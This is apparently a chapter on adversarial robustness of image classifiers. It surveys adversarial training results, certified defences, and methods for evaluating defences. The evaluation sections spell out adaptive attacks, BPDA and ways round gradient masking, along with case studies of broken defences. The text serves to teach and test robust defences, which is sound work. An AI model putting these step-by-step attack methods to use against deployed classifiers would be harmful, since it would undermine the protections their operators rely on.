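The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with normal training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. It still correctly classified about 86% of adversarial examples made on a normally trained copy, which supports the earlier point that an ordinary public model is a poor surrogate for an adversarially trained target.

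Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary training does. The network has to classify every permitted altered version of each training picture correctly, as well as the picture itself, and this takes a more complicated decision boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on MNIST, the networks gave the same answer for every digit, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

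### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the main advances at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The 2025 figures, also measured with AutoAttack, come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

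| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss (tested at 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million pictures from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
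| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer and much longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2025 result is probably the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse, a 2024 method, first for its 75.28% score on AutoAttack, but a different attack cut that score to 73.10%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing other strong results.

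TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two such lists differ. The first part rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures. The second part penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, and β sets its weight.

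TRADES scored nine points higher than the original method on the same architecture, but its loss function may not account for the whole gain. A network from a 2020 paper on overfitting reached 53.42% with ordinary PGD training, mainly because training stopped before robust accuracy on new pictures began to fall. However, that network was twice as wide.

A larger β does not always make a network more robust. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%. Earlier researchers had found 5 best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks behind most earlier records, so a defender has to tune β for each architecture.

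### More data and larger networks

Extra data made a bigger difference. In 2020, one group raised the robust accuracy of the same architecture from 57.14% to 65.87% by training it with additional photographs. Later researchers replaced those photographs with pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on only the original CIFAR-10 pictures and got 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine out of ten training pictures were generated, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

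Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises the question of whether generated pictures that closely resemble the test set give a model an unfair advantage.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how much larger networks and more data could improve robustness. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted formulas to predict robustness. The formulas suggested that earlier record holders were too large and had been trained on too few images. A network with 79 million weights then beat one with 267 million by about one percentage point with the same amount of training computation.

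Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. Training their best model took over 10^21 operations. These predictions extrapolate far from results on one family of networks, and better training methods could change them.

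One reason for the limit may be that some of the altered pictures no longer show their original class. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 adversarial pictures that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid, either because nothing was recognisable or because the picture now appeared to show something else. Without those, the model's robust accuracy was 79.49%. The team also estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly classify all the pictures the model got right. The study was very small and the judges were not independent, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255.

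### Progress on ImageNet

Researchers usually test ImageNet models at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. The 2022 figures below come from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, and the later ones from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Swin-B | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% |
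| 2024 | AdvXL, with a billion weights | 83.9% | 71.0% |

AdvXL's training used more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, its developers did most of the training on small versions of the pictures with two attack steps each, then trained briefly on full-size pictures with three steps. The training still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model. Without the shortcuts, it would have taken about 250 times as much.

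*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) raised the AutoAttack figure to 71.54%, presumably at the same budget. That is only half a point better than AdvXL, after a gain of more than 11 points the year before.

### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

With ten attack steps, each batch needs 11 forward and backward passes instead of one. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute at only nine times that of a normal training step, probably because an attack step can skip the gradient for the weights.

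"Free" adversarial training, from 2019, saves computation by using the same backward pass to produce both the gradient for the picture, which advances the attack, and the gradient for the weights, which improves the network. The defender repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. On RobustBench, this method reached 41.47% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the original method on the same architecture.

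Another option is to train against FGSM, which needs only two passes per batch. This can work, but it may also fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to about zero while accuracy on ordinary pictures stays fairly high. Mądry and colleagues had already seen networks overfit to FGSM in 2017. A single step reaches only a very restricted set of altered pictures, and the network can learn to handle those without becoming robust to other permitted changes.

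*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, at the same budget used in training:

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 12/255 | Clean accuracy, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.72% | 0.00% | 80.23% |
| FGSM with a random start | 71.47% | 0.00% | 61.65% |
| N-FGSM, which adds more noise | 73.14% | 30.17% | 62.56% |
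| lᵖ-FGSM, which adjusts the norm instead | 76.14% | 32.13% | 71.12% |

All four methods worked at the small perturbation budget. The loss is often nearly linear over such a short distance, so one step finds almost the same adversarial examples as many steps.

Methods that prevent the failure at one budget may fail at a larger one. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that N-FGSM avoided the failure at three budgets but fell to 0.00% at the largest, where ten-step training reached 4.13%.

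A defender who tests only with FGSM will probably miss the failure, because the network has learned to resist exactly that attack. It is safer to run a multi-step attack on held-out images after each pass through the training data and keep the version of the network that resists it best. In AdvXL's tests on a smaller model, single-step attacks were enough for early training when stronger training followed. After the same three-step finish, one-step and three-step early training both reached 52.5% robust accuracy under PGD, and the one-step version took half the computation.

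### Lost accuracy on ordinary pictures

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with normal training. Bunzel collected this comparison for the models on RobustBench. Among those with a published figure for the same architecture, the robust models at the usual L∞ budgets were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. These are rough estimates because the accuracies for normally trained networks come from many sources with different training methods.

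The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of pictures right, or 5 errors per 1,000. The 2025 vision transformer makes 42 errors per 1,000, so a drop of about 3.7 percentage points in accuracy means about eight times as many errors.

The trade-off may arise because a robust network has to do without the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Some theorists have argued that this makes the trade-off unavoidable.

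But the size of the loss depends on data and training. Clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2017, and the 2025 transformer is slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network was. Defenders can also combine a robust network with a normally trained one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that does this, reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

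Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose every error does the same harm and an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. In the 2017 figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7.9 points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 45.8 points on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 15% of all inputs are adversarial. Comparing the 2025 transformer with the best ordinary classifier gives a threshold of about 5%. Few services face attacks at close to either rate. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, however, the 2017 threshold drops to about 0.2%.

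### Changes not used in training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, and it still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack at that budget. Its accuracy fell sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3, even though the digits should still have been legible, because an attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to turn black and white into the same grey.

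Protection against other norms is also weaker. Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet models trained only against L∞ changes:

| Model | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (2023) | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| AdvXL (2024) | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

These budgets differ in difficulty, so comparing the models is more useful than comparing the columns. Larger-scale training clearly helped against changes the model had never trained on, but the model still misclassified more than half of the pictures under L1 changes.

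Models do worse in broader tests. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a harsh standard, because some of the strengths are presumably far beyond what the models trained on. But a real attacker can pick whichever change works, such as the crops and random lines discussed earlier, and a defender who tries to cover them all has to generate more kinds of attack during training.

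### Comparing the defender's and the attacker's computation

If a defender trains on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data) with ten attack steps per picture, each picture needs 11 pairs of forward and backward passes per epoch, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. Training then takes 50,000 × 100 × 11 = 55 million pairs, compared with 5 million for normal training. An attacker who runs 100 steps on each of 1,000 pictures needs 100,000 pairs, or 1/550 of the defender's total.

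The training would take about two hours and the attack about ten seconds at the speeds *Ignition Phase* reports for a ResNet-50 on a consumer graphics card. The attacker would need to alter 550,000 pictures to use as many passes as the defender.

The most robust models take far longer to train. Wu and colleagues trained their best vision transformer for 10,000 epochs, which at their reported speed comes to about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. A smaller version trained for 2,000 epochs took about 2.6 hours and reached 71.31% robust accuracy. The best model's robust accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher, but it took roughly 16 times as long to train.

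Meyers also concludes that attackers have a computational advantage, in a 2025 doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (not the 2023 work of the same name). In large-scale experiments, the time needed to generate adversarial examples often grew only linearly with the size of the task.

This advantage is real but easy to overstate. The defender trains once to protect every later input, and 55 million passes through a small network take little compute. Frequent retraining repeats that work each time, but it may also force attackers to redo theirs. The comparison also assumes that the attacker already has the weights, and it leaves out the access, knowledge and testing that are often the harder part of an attack.

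More computation also doesn't guarantee success. AutoAttack works on about 22% of the pictures that the 2025 transformer normally classifies correctly. An attacker who can use any of these pictures would need to try about five on average, which is only five times the work. But if the attacker needs one particular picture to work, the attack will probably fail, at least with the methods in AutoAttack.

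### Detection and purification

A detector tries to flag adversarial examples so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. The defender can leave the classifier unchanged and keep its accuracy, but false alarms will block some honest users. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its score to the attack's loss function and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in 2017.

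In purification, the defender tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier, for example by compressing the picture or rebuilding it with a generative model. This takes less training, but the defender has to purify every input. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports AutoAttack results roughly level with the best methods that use no extra data, and 1.84 percentage points better than the runner-up on ImageNet. Such scores can overstate robustness, because a purifier can cause gradient masking.

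### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input within a stated limit can alter the classifier's prediction. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet.

The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which, as *Auto-ART* notes, Cohen and colleagues established as a way to certify robustness under the L2 norm. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and classifies each copy. The system's answer is the most common class. If that class has a share p of the answers, and p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

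R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1 for about 84%, 2.33 for 99%). The proof works because a small change to the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning class cannot lose its majority.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by 8/255, the L2 distance is 1.74, three times R. Against an attacker who may change every value, the certificate covers changes of only 0.58/√3,072 per value, or about 2.7 levels out of 255. More noise could extend the certified distance, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

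The defender can only estimate p from a sample of copies, so they use a cautious lower estimate, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Using 1,000 copies takes 1,000 forward passes for each input, so smoothing moves much of the computation from training to everyday use.

A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too. It doesn't cover changes that exceed the budget, including rotations or stickers that do so. Each new input needs its own certificate, so the defender can't tell from a certified accuracy of 60% on test pictures which future inputs will be safe.

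Other methods train a network so that software can calculate limits on its outputs without random sampling. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 network, from 2020. AutoAttack left it with 32.64% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the calculated limits prove that it has at least 32.24%, so the true figure on the test set lies between the two. For the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, testers know only that robust accuracy is no higher than 44.04%. But the 2020 network gets just 44.73% of ordinary pictures right, about half as many as the 2017 one.

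## Testing whether a defence holds

The evidence for a defence without a certificate is that attacks on it failed, and researchers have often concluded that a network was robust when their attack was weak. Three re-evaluations published between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 defences and detectors, and their attacks at least partly defeated 30 of them.

### The order of an evaluation

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the most common errors in earlier tests into a checklist. An evaluation based on it goes roughly like this:

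1. Fix the threat model, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows.
2. Reproduce the defence's accuracy on unaltered pictures.
3. Run strong standard attacks, with enough steps and restarts.
4. Look for signs that the attacks are not working properly.
5. Write an adaptive attack, designed for this defence by someone who knows how it works.
6. Count a picture as robust only if it withstood every attack.

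Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly. They think a useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, including the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy every item.

In the threat model, the attacker should know how the defence works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out from the system's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions. If the defender instead adds the same list of random numbers to every output, an attacker can find the list by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

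A threat model should not limit the attacker's computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that if two networks are equally vulnerable, one is not more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra nine seconds would hardly deter a real attacker.

Reproducing a defence's accuracy on unaltered pictures confirms that the tester has the right weights and prepares the pictures correctly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) re-tested Sabre, a defence that processes each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. In the fourth version of the code, the model for MNIST digits got only 10% of unaltered digits right, no better than guessing, so any attack result on it would have been meaningless. If a defence can reject inputs, the tester should also report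 how many ordinary inputs it rejects, because a detector that rejects everything would stop every attack.

### AutoAttack

Most comparisons of robust models now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and the user has no settings to choose.

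| Component | Method | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a logit-ratio loss | Aims at nine wrong classes, one after another | 900 steps |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Random search, using only the scores | 5,000 queries |

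At the speeds estimated earlier for a ResNet-50, a picture that withstands all four takes very roughly half a second.

The logit-ratio loss corrects for inflated logits, which had made defensive distillation look robust. In its basic form, it takes the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and divides that by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two are 6 and 3, the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the ratio is still 0.5, but the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero.

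AutoAttack combines different methods because any one of them can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the version with the ratio loss. Croce and Hein ran the full set on 49 networks that do not use randomness. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the other network, the developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and their figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

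### RobustBench

RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on each network themselves instead of relying on the developers' results. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that a network can enter only if:

- its gradients are generally not zero;
- it always gives the same answer to the same picture;
- it does not run an optimisation loop each time it classifies something.

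Defences that break these rules often stop standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust. Developers must also publish a paper and share the weights with the maintainers.

AutoAttack warns the user if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of a network built on k-winners-take-all, a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it further, to 7.40%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used a tailored attack on another network of this design and reduced its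 robust accuracy to 0.16%.

The warning appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, so it doesn't appear when both fail. Defences that use randomness can make both fail, because random outputs disrupt attacks based on scores as well as those based on gradients. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, because it targets only the classifier.

Even for networks that meet all the rules, the leaderboard's figure is an upper bound on robustness. The leaderboard covers a few norms and budgets plus some ordinary image corruptions, and Croce and colleagues say that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard also has no undefended networks for comparison.

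### Counting the worst result for each picture

Suppose a tester has 1,000 pictures, and the network classifies 900 of them correctly before any attack. Of those 900, the network misclassifies 300 under attack A and 350 under attack B. Both counts include the same 200 pictures.

| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 |
| Broken only by A | 100 |
| Broken only by B | 150 |
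| Broken by both | 200 |
| Still correct | 450 |

Robust accuracy is 45%, because the classifier still labels 450 of the 1,000 pictures correctly when both attacks are tried on each one. Accuracy is 60% under attack A alone and 55% under attack B alone, but even the lower figure is too high because an attacker can try both on the same picture. Dividing 450 by the 900 pictures that were correct at the start gives 50%, which is the share of correct answers that survive, not the robust accuracy.

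Defences that use randomness make successful attacks harder to count, because the classifier may get the same picture right on one try and wrong on the next. For some of these defences, Athalye and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter rule that counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong on all ten tries. But an attacker who can resubmit a picture needs only one error. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that got unaltered pictures wrong 5–10% of the time. At 5%, someone who submits the same unaltered picture 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

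### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain but the gradient no longer leads to them:

| Form | Typical cause | Example | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful slope, or unstable arithmetic | Rounding pixel values | Replace the slope with an approximation |
| Random gradients | Random changes to the picture or the network | Resizing and padding each picture at random | Average over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation |
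| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of repeated calculations | Rebuilding each picture with a generative model | Approximate the slope, or search only among pictures the model can generate |

The repeated calculations cause trouble because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, the result is about 10^30 times too small, and if each doubles it, about 10^30 times too large.

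Developers can cause gradient masking by accident. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined took a logarithm shortly after computing exponentials. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, but on a computer they ruined the gradient.

### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack works properly. A many-step attack should not do worse than a single-step one. An attacker with the model's weights should not do worse than one without them, because having the weights only adds options. With no limit on changes, accuracy should fall to zero, as explained earlier. At a budget of 0.5, the attack can turn every picture the same grey, so the classifier can only guess.

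| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| One step beats many steps | Sabre was less accurate after one step of FGSM than after 100 steps of PGD |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A network with "thermometer" inputs, explained below, had 67% accuracy under transferred examples and 80% under its developers' white-box attack |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | A network that reads marks on ballot papers kept 16% |
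| Accuracy beats guessing at a budget of 0.5 | Sabre's developers reported 92.66% |
| Accuracy rises under attack | On spoken commands, Sabre went from 83.57% to 95.68% |

The ballot reader comes from *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which found masking in every multi-step attack on this type of network when the loss was cross-entropy. The researchers then worked on improving Auto-PGD instead of adding more attacks of the same kind. Running several similar attacks is a common mistake, because whatever stops one usually stops the others.

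Two more signs are that a larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful, and that random changes to the input produce adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random changes within the budget. Doubling the number of attack steps is also a useful check, because a higher success rate means the original run was too short.

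### Attacking a defence that rounds pixel values

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one decimal place before classifying a picture, so that 0.43 becomes 0.4. Raising 0.43 to 0.44 has no effect because both round to 0.4. The slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the original picture is also zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forwards with the real rounding, but replaces the rounding with a smoother function when computing the gradient. Rounded values are close to the originals, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged, which has a slope of 1.

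1. Round the current picture exactly as the defence does.
2. Run the network on the rounded picture and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate through the network to get the gradient for the rounded picture.
4. Use this as the gradient for the unrounded picture.
5. Take a PGD step on the unrounded picture and bring it back within the budget.
6. Repeat, and test the final picture on the complete defence.

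With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value of 0.43 might go to 0.438, 0.446 and then 0.454. The first two still round to 0.4, but the third rounds to 0.5, so rounding enlarges the change to 0.1, more than three times the budget. A value that starts at exactly 0.40 can't get past 0.431, so rounding removes the change. If the values are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it.

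Using the real rounding in step 1 matters because an attacker who ignored it completely might leave many values just short of a threshold, and the defence would then round them back. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both directions was far less effective against some defences and useless against others.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that reduced the number of colour levels in images or compressed them as JPEGs. These were two of five image-processing defences, the best of which had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet under its developers' attacks. The new attacks reduced that accuracy to zero.

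Rounding can help when the data are very simple. In MNIST, most pixels are almost black or almost white. Under the usual budget, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and rounding to 0 or 1 makes it black again. When Carlini attacked a version of Sabre that did this, BPDA succeeded only 21% of the time, but it succeeded every time when Sabre rounded to one decimal place.

BPDA works only if the replacement behaves roughly like the real step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it indiscriminately on functions without a slope. It can also weaken an attack that doesn't need it, as happened with the first version of Sabre.

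### Writing an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack begins with finding out why standard attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code for each defence, guessed where its weak point was, and wrote a loss function to target it. If the attack failed, they used what they learned to revise it. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because a simple attack is easier to fix.

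Sometimes better attack settings are enough to break a defence. One defence combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01, but they had used only ten attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps lowered it to 20% at 50 steps and 10% at 250, and making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

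To break some other defences, an attacker has to give the attack a new goal. One detector added random noise to each input and checked how much the logits changed. It caught PGD examples because the classifier was unusually confident about them, and Carlini-Wagner examples because they were so close to the boundary that noise pushed them back over it. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture of another class and altered the input until its logits matched that picture's. The classifier was then about as confident about the altered input as about a normal picture, and the input was about as far from the boundary. The detector's developers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. It caught 17% of the new ones, or 10% in a more elaborate version, and none after the attackers also averaged over the noise.

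A third defence had a separate detector for each class. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack that tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. This wasted much of the budget, because an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier outputs. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier and then that class's detector, and kept the best result, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

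### The re-evaluations up to 2020

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Some failed against an attacker who did not know a detector was present, and all ten failed against attacks designed for them. Carlini and colleagues later discouraged researchers from citing this work to justify testing only against unaware attackers. They consider such testing a bare minimum.

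Another 2017 study, by He and colleagues, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. According to Athalye and colleagues, it found that a combination is usually not much stronger than its best member. Tramèr and colleagues later got the same result with three newer combinations, reducing the accuracy of each to 5% or less.

Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. They tested each under the threat model its developers had chosen.

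| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Picture processing, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0% |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
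| PixelDefend, which rebuilds pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which does the same with another kind of model | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on gradient masking. Defense-GAN held up best of these, but partly because it worked imperfectly. The researchers found adversarial examples that a perfect version would have left unchanged, but the real one altered them enough that many no longer fooled the classifier.

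By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and reported the result for every one. Their attacks got past all thirteen. Twelve of the teams behind the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

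| Defence, on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixing each input with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, which deletes pixels and fills them in | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Generative classifier built from one detector per class | 55% | 37% |

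Some of these networks were still fairly robust afterwards, but the new idea contributed little to that robustness. The network behind the picture-mixing defence had 42.5% robust accuracy without the mixing, so the mixing had added almost nothing to its robustness.

### Cases since 2024

Sabre is a defence that appeared at a top computer security conference in 2024. Its developers reported that the best attacks against it succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini broke it by changing one line of code. The developers released three more versions, and he broke each with another small change.

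| Version | Why the developers' attack failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA had replaced a good gradient with a poor one | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| 2 | New rounding code gave gradients pointing the wrong way | Added BPDA | 0% |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels gave gradients of zero | Skipped the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| 4 | PGD steps made the network more accurate | Reversed the direction of the steps | 4% |

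The developers released their CIFAR-10 network only with version 3, so Carlini had to train his own for versions 1 and 2. His results for versions 3 and 4 do not have this weakness. Expert reviewers had accepted the original paper even though several of its figures were impossible, such as 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere looked much more convincing. It makes several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its developers tested it with AutoAttack. They also found that when attacks could change a picture by any amount, the changes looked like the target class, which is typical of robust networks.

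Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began by testing the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found it only 60% of the time. They traced the masking to the defence's randomness and to CrossMax, its rule for combining predictions. They then built a stronger attack one piece at a time:

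| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attacking a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps and a loss based on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from 100 pictures, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues could not test the developers' strongest versions, which added adversarial training, because these were not public.

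Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found an error in the first version of this re-evaluation. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's result instead of from the original picture, so the total change could be ten times the allowed limit. The researchers now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program, which would catch this kind of error.

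*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each picture. One model appeared robust because of gradient masking. Two others, designed to rebuild pictures realistically, lost only a little accuracy under adaptive attacks. Against one of these two, attacks using true gradients were usually the best or nearly so, which suggests that masking wasn't protecting it. But at a budget of 16/255, an approximate gradient sometimes did better, which is a warning sign of masking. The results include no attacks by an outside group, so they are weaker evidence than a failed attempt by people who wanted to break the defence.

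### Why adversarial training usually survives

Of the nine ICLR defences, the two that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both used adversarial training. The cascade version had little accuracy for an attack to remove, since its developers claimed only about 16% at a budget of 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70%. Mądry and colleagues' network has since become a standard target for new attacks. Its robust accuracy has dropped by less than two percentage points since their own PGD test, and by 2021 the best two attacks on a separate leaderboard for this network differed by 0.03 points.

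Adversarial training adds nothing to the finished network that could break the gradient. PGD fools the network on about half of all pictures, a sign that the attack is working normally. The developers have already run a strong attack millions of times during training, so the network has learned to handle the adversarial examples that are easy to find with gradients.

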